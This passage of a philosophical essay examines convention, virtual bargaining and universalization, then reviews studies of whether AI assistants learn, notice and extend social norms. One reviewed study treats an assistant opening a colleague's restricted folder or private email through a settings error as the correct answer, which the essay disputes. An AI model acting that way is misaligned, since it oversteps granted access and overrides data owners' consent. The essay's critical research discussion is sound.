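But a rule can have several purposes. The park rule might protect quiet, clean air or children's safety, and a silent electric cart threatens only their safety. Lawyers can look up why a council passed a rule, but nobody passed the rule at the crossing. People have to guess its purpose, and a driver may guess differently from a scooter rider. A bad rule can also have a clear purpose. In a society that returns runaway slaves, someone who extends the custom according to its purpose will conclude that people should also hand over letters saying where the runaways are hiding.

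### What the others would agree to

Misyak, Melkonyan and colleagues (2014) propose in *Unwritten rules* that the rules people use to coordinate emerge from continuing **virtual bargaining**, in which people decide what to do by imagining what those affected would agree to if they could negotiate. For example, suppose two players each choose "high" or "low" without communicating. They win a large prize if both choose high, a small prize if both choose low, and nothing otherwise.

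High is obviously the right choice, but standard game theory has trouble explaining why. Each player should match the other's choice, so both choosing high and both choosing low are equilibria. Warwick Business School's *Why do we queue* explains that players can escape this circular reasoning by imagining a conversation. They would agree on high at once, so they don't need to talk. But the larger prize also stands out, so choosing high in this game doesn't show that people imagine an agreement rather than just notice the best option.

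Games with conflicting interests are more informative. *When rules are over-ruled* (Levine, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2024) describes a game in which the first player gets 10 and the second gets 9 if both choose A. If both choose B, the first gets 1 and the second gets 11, and if they choose differently, neither gets anything. The first player would never agree to B, so both should choose A. A also gives the larger total here, but the option people would agree to doesn't always do so. In an example from *Resource rational contractualism*, ten tokens are worth $1 each to one person and $2 each to another. The total is largest if the second person gets them all, but the first would probably not agree.

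People can use the same method to decide when to break a rule. Suppose employees must send their supervisor a progress report by five on Friday, but one has spent all day helping her with an emergency. She would surely agree that his report can wait. If she had recently complained that he wasn't getting enough done, she probably wouldn't agree. Doctors reason similarly when they operate on an unconscious crash victim because they assume he would consent if he could.

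### The neighbour's blue house

Levine, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues tested the idea with a story that no existing rule was designed for. A rich stranger offers a man called Hank between $100 and $1 million to do something to his neighbour's property, such as painting the mailbox or the whole house blue, spilling bleach on the lawn, or demolishing the house. In another version, the stranger threatens to kill Hank's son if he refuses. Each of 360 participants considered ten kinds of damage at one level of offer and said whether Hank could morally accept. Another 100 people said how much money they would want to let someone do these things to their own property.

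Participants were more willing to let Hank accept when the offer was larger, and less willing when the damage was of a kind people would want more compensation for. This pattern comes from a minority of participants. The other 59.7% rejected every case they saw, as would someone who strictly applied the rule "leave other people's property alone" and ignored the size of the offer.

Someone who only wanted the greatest total benefit would also have considered both the offer and the damage, so the researchers asked how much of the money Hank should give his neighbour. Many participants said half. Others chose roughly enough to compensate the neighbour, provided the offer could cover it, and a neighbour might accept either amount.

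In a second experiment, Hank picks a stranger, Steve, from the phone book and must decide whether to paint Steve's house for $1 million without being able to reach him first. Hank has also read about Carol, whose house someone repainted by mistake. Of 163 participants, 42.3% said Hank should accept and pay only Steve, and 41.7% said he should refuse. Nobody said he should pay only Carol, and 1.8% wanted him to give the money to charity, which would probably have done the most good. So most participants who said Hank could accept thought he owed something to Steve, whose agreement he needed.

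A third experiment, run twice with 727 participants in total, described the neighbour either as reasonable and likely to agree, or as very unreasonable and likely to refuse even if agreeing would make him better off. Participants chose "accept and share the money" more often when the neighbour was reasonable. This is the most direct evidence for virtual bargaining, because the offer and the paint were the same in both versions. It isn't conclusive, because the unreasonable neighbour was also "incredibly protective of his house", and participants may have thought he would suffer more.

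Imagining other people's agreement is also easy to abuse, and even an honest person can guess wrongly. A man who wants the stranger's money may persuade himself that his neighbour never liked the lawn.

### What if everyone felt free to do it?

People can't imagine a negotiation among a whole town. Levine and her co-authors suggest that they sometimes use **universalization** as a shortcut instead, judging an act by asking what would happen if everyone felt free to do it.

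Asking what would happen if everyone felt free to do something is different from asking what would happen if everyone did it. Society would collapse if everyone became a dentist, but everyone is already free to become one and few people want to. The same change solves the problem that the Monday shopper posed for Kant's test, because everyone already feels free to shop on Monday mornings and the shops are still empty.

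Levine, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2020), in *The logic of universalization guides moral judgment*, tested this with problems in which an act is harmless if a few people do it and disastrous if many do. In one, twenty people on holiday by a lake are fishing sustainably when a powerful new hook becomes available. Nothing bad happens if fewer than three people use it, but if more than seven do, the fish will be gone by the end of the summer. John wants to use the hook, and he knows from asking the other 19 that none of them will.

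In one version, the others aren't interested in catching more fish. In the other, they would all like to use the hook but have decided not to because they worry about the fish. In both versions, John would do no harm by using the hook, and the town has no rule against it. Yet 76% of participants said he could use it when the others weren't interested, and only 44% said so when they were.

One explanation is that John seems to exploit the others' restraint, violating the principle of fair play. In a separate group, 56% found unfairness a convincing reason why his act was wrong, but 86% found it convincing that the results would be bad if everyone did it. A second experiment makes the fair-play explanation less likely. The others again liked the idea of the hook, but they were committed to traditional fishing and didn't know that the hook could endanger the fish. More participants objected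 to John's using it when widespread use would destroy the fishery than when it would do no harm.

In a third experiment, participants considered a case in which John, who ran a tour boat, wanted to use a new motor oil that would harm the fish if many people used it. Losing fish wouldn't have hurt John's own business, but participants still took account of the harm to the fishermen. The table shows the percentage who said John could use the oil.

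| What John wants to do | No harm if everyone felt free | Harm if everyone felt free |
|---|---|---|
| Use the hook (others' interest varied) | 76% | 44% |
| Use the hook (danger to the fish varied) | 93% | 51% |
| Use the motor oil (others' interest varied) | 71% | 42% |

Levine and colleagues also wrote the idea as a formula. Let U(n) be how well things go for everyone when n people do the act, and let k be the number who would do it if they felt free. The chance that someone judges the act acceptable is

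1 / (1 + e^x), where x = τ(U(0) − U(k)) + β.

Here τ is how much the person cares about the harm, and β is how strict they are when there is no harm. With τ = 1.4, β = −1.15 and a drop of 1 in U when the fishery collapses, the formula gives 76% if nobody else is interested and 44% if everyone is, matching the first experiment. This match alone doesn't support the formula, because two adjustable numbers can fit any two percentages.

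A harder test varied how many of the others were interested, from none to 19, and placed the danger point either between 4 and 7 users or between 10 and 13. Approval dropped most sharply around both danger points, and one pair of values for τ and β fitted both sets of answers well. These results describe only the 27% of participants whose answers varied. Another 55% always said John could use the hook, and 18% always said he couldn't. The researchers excluded half of the 700 people recruited because they failed questions checking that they had understood and accepted the story.

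Children show a weaker version of the pattern. Researchers told children aged 4 to 11 about a boy who wants to take a stone from a path for his collection. The children were more likely to say this was okay if no other child wanted a stone. Of those who heard both versions of the story, 79.4% gave the same answer to each, 14.4% objected only when other children wanted stones too, and 6.1% objected only when they didn't.

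People must decide how to describe John's action before they can universalize it, so universalization doesn't solve the problem of how to extend a rule to new cases. The lake would be ruined if everyone were allowed to use the hook, but not if only people called John were allowed to use it, and only on July 17. Levine and colleagues say they don't yet know how people choose the right description. Perhaps people use the features that stand out to them, in which case universalization depends on salience.

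### Rules, effort and stakes

The strict rule-followers and the people who imagined a bargain may both have been using shortcuts in place of a real negotiation. According to *Resource rational contractualism*, everyone affected by a decision would ideally negotiate, but this takes too much time and effort, so people can imagine the negotiation or rely on a similar past agreement. They can also agree on something more general than a single case. Parents who agree that one of them will collect the children every Wednesday needn't discuss it each week. Close friends may settle, mostly without saying so, how much weight to give each other's needs, and then use this to decide whether to collect a friend's dry cleaning when they have a deadline.

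A rule saves effort only if it covers many cases. A ban on stealing from a woman in a floral dress at a particular café on 7 May would never give a wrong answer, but it would hardly ever be useful. A broader rule is useful more often, but it will sometimes cover cases nobody had in mind.

Levine, Franklin and colleagues (2025), in *Resource Rational Contractualism Should Guide AI Alignment*, express the choice between these methods as a calculation. The best method is the one with the highest value of

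expected mutual benefit − cost of using the method,

where they measure mutual benefit by Nash's product of gains. Suppose a man wonders whether to borrow a ladder from his neighbour, who is away. Leaving it alone takes no thought and gains nothing. Working out whether she would mind costs him effort worth 1. If he only wants to change a light bulb, thinking about it might gain 0.5 on average, so he should follow the rule and leave the ladder where it is. If a broken gutter is flooding both houses, thinking might gain 50, so it is well worth the effort.

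It is hard to decide when to rethink a rule, because a person has to know roughly how much thinking will help before starting. If people had to work out the imagined bargain every time to check whether the rule was right, the rule would save them no effort. Levine, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues suggest that people may reconsider a rule when a situation is unusual. That is plausible, because people can notice that something is strange before they have worked out what to do about it. Trujillo, Zhang and colleagues (2025) have begun to develop the theory into a probabilistic model in *Resource-Rational Virtual Bargaining for Moral Judgment*.

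But high stakes are a reason to imagine a bargain only when the other people don't have to anticipate the result. Although a mistake at a crossing can kill someone, a driver would be more dangerous if he stopped following the rule to work out what each pedestrian would agree to, because nobody could predict what he would do. High stakes are also a reason to ask the people involved, if there is time. Ana doesn't need to imagine what Ben would say about the video call, because she can ring him.

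In the blue house experiment, most participants accepted Hank damaging the property when his son's life was at risk, which gives some support to the claim about stakes. But this doesn't show that participants imagined a bargain, because they could have been following a rule that saving a life comes before protecting property.

### Is the answer still conventional?

Critics can object that someone who imagines an agreement is no longer following a convention. The custom of leaving a neighbour's house alone doesn't determine how to divide $1 million from a mysterious stranger. If Hank decides he owes half, he seems to be relying on an idea of fairness that isn't in the custom.

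One reply is that the idea of fairness may itself be conventional. *Resource rational contractualism* notes that people in many cultures split unexpected gains equally, even with strangers they will never meet again. Participants who gave the neighbour half may have been applying this custom, without imagining any negotiation.

A more ambitious reply is that conventions are stored agreements. Chater (2023), in *How could we make a social robot*, compares them to case law, where past decisions shape each new one, which then becomes a precedent. On this view, queuing and holding doors open result from many earlier imagined bargains. Someone who imagines a new bargain is working out again what a convention already stores.

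This fits only some conventions well. Skyrms's simulated populations reached conventions by chance, without their members imagining anything. "Vehicles always go first" may have taken hold because cars are heavy and pedestrians fear them. It would be odd to call that rule a stored agreement if pedestrians would never have accepted it in a fair negotiation.

Taking account of what the neighbour wants doesn't import a moral standard, because what he wants is a fact about him. But the imagined negotiation also needs rules about who takes part and whether they can use threats or other people's desperation. *Resource rational contractualism* discusses a worker who accepts terrible pay and conditions because he has nothing better. Ordinary bargaining theory predicts this agreement, yet many people think it is wrong. If the imagined bargain reflects everyone's actual power, it will often reproduce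 unfair conventions. If it ignores unfair advantages, the critics are right that it relies on a standard of fairness that doesn't come from the bargain, much as Gauthier's proviso did.

Conventionalists can still say that a community's customs determine when people may reason this way. Levine, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues assume that virtual bargaining is partly a cultural norm and that their participants' culture accepted it. Some groups of friends accept "I knew you wouldn't mind" as an excuse for borrowing a coat, while others expect people to ask. In the first group, someone who borrows a coat without asking is following a shared understanding, though that understanding doesn't determine what her friend would agree to.

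Experiments could help separate these explanations. Levine, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues suggest telling people who refuse to let Hank paint the house that the neighbour is out of town but would be happy with the paint if he got enough money. People who are strictly following the rule should still refuse, because the neighbour hasn't consented, while those who had imagined an angry neighbour should change their minds.

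That test wouldn't show whether people were extending their own convention or replacing it. To find out, researchers could give groups different histories, as Guala and Mittone did when their groups settled on red or blue. Some groups could learn that whoever arrives first takes a prize, and others that the player on the right takes it. All would then face the same new case, in which players could also share the prize on terms everyone would accept if they could talk. If each group continued its own rule, its convention would be guiding it. If all the groups shared the prize in the same way, whatever they had learned, imagined agreement would explain their choices better.

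Researchers could test whether people treat conventions as stored agreements by telling participants where a rule came from. If they do, participants should be less willing to extend the rule to a new case after learning that those it burdens would never have agreed to it. If participants are just as willing, they probably see the rule as simply what people do.

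## Whether convention can guide an AI system in unfamiliar situations

Suppose Ana lets an AI assistant answer her messages. Ben writes, "You're free on Thursday, so I'll tell my sister she doesn't need to come," and the assistant replies, "Great, see you then!" If Ben had said this in person and Ana had nodded, she would probably have had a duty to go. But she hasn't seen Ben's message, and people haven't yet settled whether a reply from someone's assistant counts as that person's word.

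In an unfamiliar situation, an AI assistant could follow the norms of the people it is dealing with or work out what they would agree to. A sceptic can object that convention helps with neither task where no convention has formed.

### Following the norms of the setting

Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2024), in *A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence*, argue that an AI system should adapt its behaviour to the setting, as people do when they act one way with friends and another at the office. They want it to act appropriately even in the many unusual settings its designers never considered. What suits a comedy-writing assistant may not suit a customer-service assistant, so no single standard of good behaviour covers both.

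On their definition, a norm exists where people in general customarily approve of some behaviour or disapprove of its opposite. An AI system can observe approval and disapproval more easily than what people believe about one another, which Bicchieri's definition relies on and which the system can't observe directly. Some norms are hard to write down. For example, people broadly agree about when someone is standing too close in conversation, but they couldn't state the rule precisely.

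AI researchers usually describe their task as "alignment", which often means getting a system to pursue the goals of the person using it. Leibo and colleagues think this is the wrong model for a whole society. People can live together without sharing goals because they have ways to prevent and settle conflicts, and trying to give everyone the same values may lead to one group imposing its values on the rest.

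Leibo and colleagues are fairly optimistic about how much today's systems have learned. In 2016, AI safety researchers worried that a cleaning robot couldn't tell that it should throw away a sweet wrapper but keep a mobile phone. A language model can already infer that someone probably owns the phone, and its user can simply tell it to behave as a human cleaner would.

The legal scholar Gillian Hadfield thinks an AI system also needs **normative competence**, the ability to learn from interaction which rules a group enforces. In *Reading the Room* (Wynn, Satija and colleagues, 2026), she and her co-authors argue that norms are too numerous, too arbitrary and too quick to change for a model to learn them all in training. They therefore criticise methods that fix a target in advance, including Anthropic's "constitutional AI", which trains a model to follow a document setting out desired behaviour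 and ethical principles. But a written document and normative competence can work together. A company could write that its model should normally follow local customs, and the model would still have to find out what those customs were.

An AI system that follows the norms of its setting can end up behaving badly, because, as Leibo and colleagues accept, shared standards can stabilise bad behaviour as well as good. In a town where vehicles always go first, a self-driving car that follows this norm will make every pedestrian wait. A designer who wants the car to do better needs a standard other than local convention.

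It is also unclear whether following a community's norms makes an AI system a member of that community. Leibo and colleagues distinguish two ideas of what makes someone a person. One is the ability to reason and use language, which they think machines now have, at least by some measures. The other is taking part in a political community, which depends partly on whether the other members recognise the newcomer as one of them. So we couldn't settle the question just by examining the system. At present, Ben would presumably complain about the message to Ana, not to her assistant.

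### Working out what people would agree to

Levine and colleagues propose that AI systems should choose whether to apply stored rules, imagine a negotiation or hold a real one based on the effort required and the stakes, as people seem to do. They consider real negotiation especially important when a new situation affects many people and needs a definite settlement.

They argue that this approach would help AI systems interpret human rules. Suppose a sign reads "emergency vehicles only". An ordinary car carrying a doctor to the emergency should perhaps get through, while an ambulance whose driver is visiting a friend should not. Or suppose a town bans noise after 10 p.m., but every neighbour has agreed to a New Year's Eve party that will run past then. A police officer who doesn't know about the agreement would reasonably stop the party. An AI system that knew about it, and understood the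 ban as a substitute for asking everyone, could recommend an exception.

The method also gives a sensible answer about Ben's message, even if nobody has made a rule about assistants. Ana and Ben would surely agree that the assistant should check with her before accepting, since this would take her a few seconds and save them both a misunderstanding.

The proposal requires that the imagined agreement involve no deception, manipulation or coercion, and that it leave everyone better off than they would be without it. These conditions still allow an agreement in which a worker accepts terrible pay because he has no better option.

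### Where no convention has formed

If nobody has dealt with a situation before, people don't know what to expect of one another in it, so an AI system can't discover a rule by studying them more closely. It can only extend an old rule, and there are several ways to do that. Ana's assistant could reasonably compare its reply to a nod from Ana, which would commit her, or to a remark by a housemate who picked up her phone, which wouldn't.

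An assistant that thousands of people use may also create the convention it is looking for. People will soon learn to ignore what it says if it always accepts invitations cheerfully without asking, but they will learn to rely on it if it always checks first. Since neither convention exists yet, the designers need some other reason to prefer one of them.

One reply is that complete gaps in convention are rare. Wynn and colleagues point out that groups classify almost every action as acceptable or unacceptable. A rule that people may choose their own books is as much a norm as a rule against reading blasphemous ones. But a group that has decided to allow something differs from one that has never considered it. Before assistants could answer messages, nobody had forbidden them to accept invitations, and it would be odd to treat that lack of a rule as permission.

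An AI system can therefore go wrong in three ways:

- **It may not know the norm.** A new assistant in an office may not know that people there never book meetings on Friday afternoons.
- **It may know the norm but not see that it applies.** A robot sent to fetch a mug may know that people should ask before borrowing things, but not notice that this mug is on someone's desk.
- **There may be no norm.** The assistant that answers Ben may know everything there is to know about how Ana's friends behave and still find no settled understanding about assistants.

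An AI system that doesn't know a norm could learn it by observing more, and paying closer attention to the situation could help it recognize that a norm applies. Neither would help where no norm exists, so the system would have to ask someone or rely on some other standard.

### Learning a rule by watching

Wynn and colleagues wrote 48 arbitrary rules to test whether language models could learn rules that were new to them. Thirty-eight concerned wording or formatting, such as including a check mark or using the word "true" exactly twice. The other ten involved made-up words, such as writing "drendal" instead of "and".

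Two copies of GPT-5 Nano that had been given the rule discussed exam questions with a newcomer, Gemma-3 4B, that had not. If the newcomer's latest message followed the rule, the others shared their reasoning, which helped it answer correctly. If the message broke the rule, they replied only "No response." The newcomer mostly observed at first and took part more often over the 50 questions.

A newcomer that had only a record of its last ten discussions hardly learned the rules, even when the researchers used a version of Claude Sonnet. They then added another model to edit the newcomer's messages to fit the group. With Gemma 4 31B as the editor, messages followed the rule 68.5% of the time, compared with 35.8% for Qwen3 8B and 34.5% for GPT-5 Nano.

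Some of the remaining errors may have been mistakes in applying rules the models had already learned. Messages followed rules that needed one small change, such as adding a symbol, about 61% of the time, but followed rules about exact counts only 17% of the time. A model could have learned that it must use "true" exactly twice and still miscount.

In another experiment, members of the group had personal habits that nobody enforced. In one case the real rule was to include a lightning bolt, but some messages also contained a star, the word "side" or the invented word "velmish". The editing model inferred that every message must include all four. In general, the models that most often followed the real rule also copied the most habits.

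Copying everything is reasonable when it has no downside, because a message that includes every habit will also include whatever the rule requires. So the researchers limited messages to 200 words and gave group members long-winded habits, such as opening with a sonnet. Preschool children copy fewer pointless actions when copying has a downside. The models apparently didn't become more selective, since they kept the real rule less often and also answered fewer questions correctly. With Gemma 4 31B as the editor, both results fell by more than half.

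One version of the editor unsurprisingly copied habits, because it was told to match the patterns in the transcripts. Versions that compared answered and unanswered messages also copied habits, though somewhat less. Their copying is better evidence that the models couldn't tell an enforced rule from a habit.

The experiment measures ignorance of the norm, because the models could not have known the rule beforehand. Wynn and colleagues say the problem is not merely one of scale, but their results don't rule out scale as the whole explanation, since Gemma 4 31B did about twice as well as the other editors and most of the models were small.

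### Noticing that a rule applies

Zhao, Song and colleagues (2026), in *NormAct*, tested familiar norms instead, such as waiting in a queue, using a pedestrian crossing and staying out of private rooms. They created 550 simulated scenes, each shown from the viewpoint of an agent with an ordinary goal. The agent could always reach the goal with or without breaking the norm. The instructions didn't mention the norm, but something visible in the scene made it relevant.

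GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3 Pro each planned a series of actions for every scene. On average, they reached the goal 67.4% of the time but followed the norm only 24.7% of the time. They followed it 43.9% of the time when given a general hint, such as a reminder about traffic rules, and 63.8% when given the exact rule. For private rooms, they followed the norm 0.7% of the time with no hint and 71.3% with the exact rule.

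The researchers then gave Gemini 3 Pro other kinds of help. The table shows the percentage of scenes in which it succeeded.

| What the model received | Reached the goal | Kept the norm | Did both |
|---|---|---|---|
| No hint | 77.6% | 21.6% | 19.5% |
| General kind of norm | 78.9% | 43.5% | 43.5% |
| Exact rule | 74.9% | 70.4% | 59.6% |
| Description of the relevant objects | 67.5% | 67.1% | 50.2% |
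| Five general norms from a database | 83.6% | 24.5% | 23.1% |
| Hint from a model trained to spot norms | 74.2% | 50.2% | 46.0% |

The description of objects helped almost as much as the exact rule, even though it didn't state any norm. General norms from a database of 150,000 entries helped very little. This suggests Gemini 3 Pro usually contained the norm but didn't identify it as relevant. Leibo and colleagues may be right that a language model has information about whose phone is whose, but it may not use that information when told only to tidy the room.

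The comparison probably exaggerates the difference. A person wrote the descriptions, and their choice of which objects to mention hinted at what mattered. Nobody checked whether the five norms from the database were relevant to the scene.

Stating the rule also didn't prevent every failure. As the hints became more explicit, failures to recognise the norm fell from 47.3% of all trials to 12.5%, but models sacrificed the goal to the norm, or the norm to the goal, more often, with such cases rising from 6.8% to 21.9%. For example, a robot told not to enter private rooms might stay out of them but never deliver the parcel.

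### Pedestrians and vehicles

*Learning social norms enhances compatibility in dynamic human—AI coordination* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) turned the problem of the driver and the pedestrian into a computer game. Two players approached a crossing, one controlling a vehicle and the other a pedestrian. Each started with 50 points and lost some by changing speed. Whoever crossed first gained another 50. A collision left the vehicle player with −100 and the pedestrian with −150. The 96 participants played 3,456 of these encounters with one another, each lasting about six seconds.

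The researchers found three differences between encounters in which the two players scored well together and those in which they scored badly.

One was *outcome predictability*. In good encounters, it soon became clear who would go first. The researchers measured uncertainty by estimating the probability, p, of each possible outcome (vehicle first, pedestrian first or collision) and calculating

h = −Σ p log₂ p.

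If the three outcomes are equally likely, h is about 1.58. If one has a 90% chance and the others 5% each, h is about 0.57. In good encounters, h fell quickly.

Another feature, which they called *value alignment*, was that one player claimed priority while the other gave way. They used an angle to express how much each player seemed to care about the other's result, from 0° for complete selfishness to 90° for complete altruism. In good encounters, the two angles soon added up to about 90°. A lower total meant that both players were racing ahead, and a higher total meant that both were holding back.

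The last feature was *advantage awareness*. The player whose starting position or speed gave an advantage usually went first, and the other accepted this.

The researchers then had five language models take over from human players at selected moments and choose speeds for the next two seconds, while the opponent repeated the recorded human moves. Some instructions described only the game, and others also explained the three principles. The table compares the models with the human players they replaced. A separate program trained on the human encounters estimated the collision risks and chances of going first.

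| Model | Game description only | Three principles added |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash, Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite, Llama-4-Maverick | Higher collision risk, no more likely to go first | Lower collision risk, about as likely to go first |
| Doubao-Seed-2.0-Lite | Higher collision risk, more likely to go first | Similar collision risk, more likely to go first |
| GPT-5.4-Mini | Lower collision risk, less likely to go first | Lower collision risk, less likely to go first but by a smaller margin |

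Telling the models to infer the other player's intentions didn't clearly work better than only describing the game. Telling them to avoid risk prevented collisions but made them too cautious.

The language models were too slow to play against people directly, so the researchers trained small, fast programs to imitate DeepSeek's choices. In live games, pairs made up of a person and the program based on the three principles scored nearly four times as much as pairs using the version without the principles, and 43% more than pairs of two people. The live games did not test DeepSeek itself.

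Programs that learned only by imitating human players did worse than the one based on the three principles. As Sugden's account of conventions predicts, two copies of the same program scored much better together when the program included advantage awareness, because without it nothing determined which copy should yield.

The experiment shows that models can use a human pattern of behaviour once someone describes it to them. It doesn't show whether the models hadn't known the norm or hadn't seen that it applied, because the same instructions explained the principles and told the models to use them. The researchers looked for what produced high scores and didn't ask whether the players thought anyone ought to yield, so what they found is closer to a convention than to a social norm.

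The convention may not be fair either. Even when the starting positions and speeds favoured neither side, vehicles tended to go first, probably because pedestrians had more to lose in a collision. An AI driver that learns advantage awareness from these encounters will learn to expect the more vulnerable party to wait. We can't judge from high combined scores whether pedestrians could reasonably object to that.

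### Opening a colleague's files

Levine and colleagues tested whether models could recognise when to break a rule. They used 240 stories about AI assistants, half easy and half hard. In one hard story, an assistant working for a researcher called Mark needs a single figure to complete a grant application worth $1 million. The figure is in a restricted folder belonging to Mark's collaborator, who can't be reached. The assistant knows it shouldn't open restricted files, but a mistake in the settings lets it read this one. In the easy version, the figure would save Mark about 15 minutes, and the folder holds confidential genetic data about patients.

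DeepSeek R1, Gemini 2.5 Flash, o3 and o4-mini, all models from 2025, answered the stories under four sets of instructions:

- With instructions just to say yes or no, they did reasonably well and wrote very little, but made more mistakes on the hard stories.
- With instructions to find and apply the obvious rules, they also wrote little. They got the easy stories right and did badly on the hard ones.
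- With instructions to imagine a negotiation, they were nearly perfect on both kinds but wrote the most.
- With instructions to choose between rules and negotiation according to how unusual the case was and how much was at stake, they came between the last two in both accuracy and length.

These scores depend heavily on the answer key, which the authors wrote themselves, based on what would benefit everyone in the story. The correct answer was to break the rule in every hard story and to keep it in every easy one. The negotiation instructions told the models to look for the greatest mutual benefit, treat the result as the moral answer and set aside other ideas about rights. A model that followed these instructions faithfully was therefore bound to do well. The experiment is good evidence that the models could carry out the method, but not that the method gives the right answer.

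The authors' answers are open to dispute. Dr Chen might be happy to help with the application, but there is no mention in the story of him getting any of the money, and he might have reasons for keeping his data private. In another story, the assistant can save a project by searching the private email archive of an absent colleague, Chloe. She stands to gain a share of a bonus and two years of job security, so her consent is more plausible. Even so, some people would want an assistant to leave her archive alone. Many participants likewise thought Hank should turn down the stranger's $1 million rather than paint a house without its owner's consent. Their judgment would probably count as wrong under an answer key like this one.

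The negotiation instructions also told the models to assume that their answer wouldn't set a precedent, which is a strange assumption for an assistant that many people use. If every assistant opened restricted files whenever the owner would probably agree, Dr Chen could no longer rely on a restricted folder to keep anything private from assistants. Levine and colleagues list universalization as a method an AI system might use, but none of their four sets of instructions asked for it.

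The experiment doesn't really measure any of the three failures. Each hard story states a rule that obviously covers the case, and the question is whether the assistant should make an exception. The stories come closest to cases without a norm, because the rule's makers probably hadn't imagined such a situation, but a rule that fits badly is still different from no rule. The instructions for applying rules treat the absence of a rule as permission, and no story tests whether that is wise.

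### A test that could separate the positions

A better test would get its answers from the people affected by the results. Researchers could recruit groups who already share an office, a laboratory or a house, and ask the members privately what their rules are. They could also ask what each member would allow an assistant to do in some unusual situations. The groups should have different customs, so that an assistant couldn't succeed by following general opinion.

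The researchers would then need to record three abilities separately. They could check whether the assistant had learned a group's rule by asking it to state the rule. They could check whether it noticed that the rule applied by giving it an ordinary task without mentioning the rule. They could also include situations on which members had given conflicting answers, to see whether the assistant recognised that the group had not settled the matter and asked someone.

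To compare the positions, some assistants would extend the group's existing rules, some would act on an imagined agreement, and some would ask before doing anything new. Members would then say whether they had any complaints. If the assistants that imagined an agreement usually predicted correctly what people would allow, and people were content with the assistants' actions, that would support Levine and colleagues. If people complained about things they had privately said they would allow, they would evidently care about being asked, not only about whether they would have agreed. If members of the same group often couldn't predict one another's answers, the sceptic would be right that their conventions gave no guidance in those cases.

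The test should run for several months, because people would change their behaviour in response to the assistants. Ben might learn to ring Ana instead of trusting her messages. The researchers should also include groups with rules that burden some members more than others, such as an office where the newest employee always stays late. Even if most of the office is happy with an assistant that enforces this rule, that doesn't show it should. The researchers would have to find out what the newest employee thinks, and whether the others could justify the rule to her.
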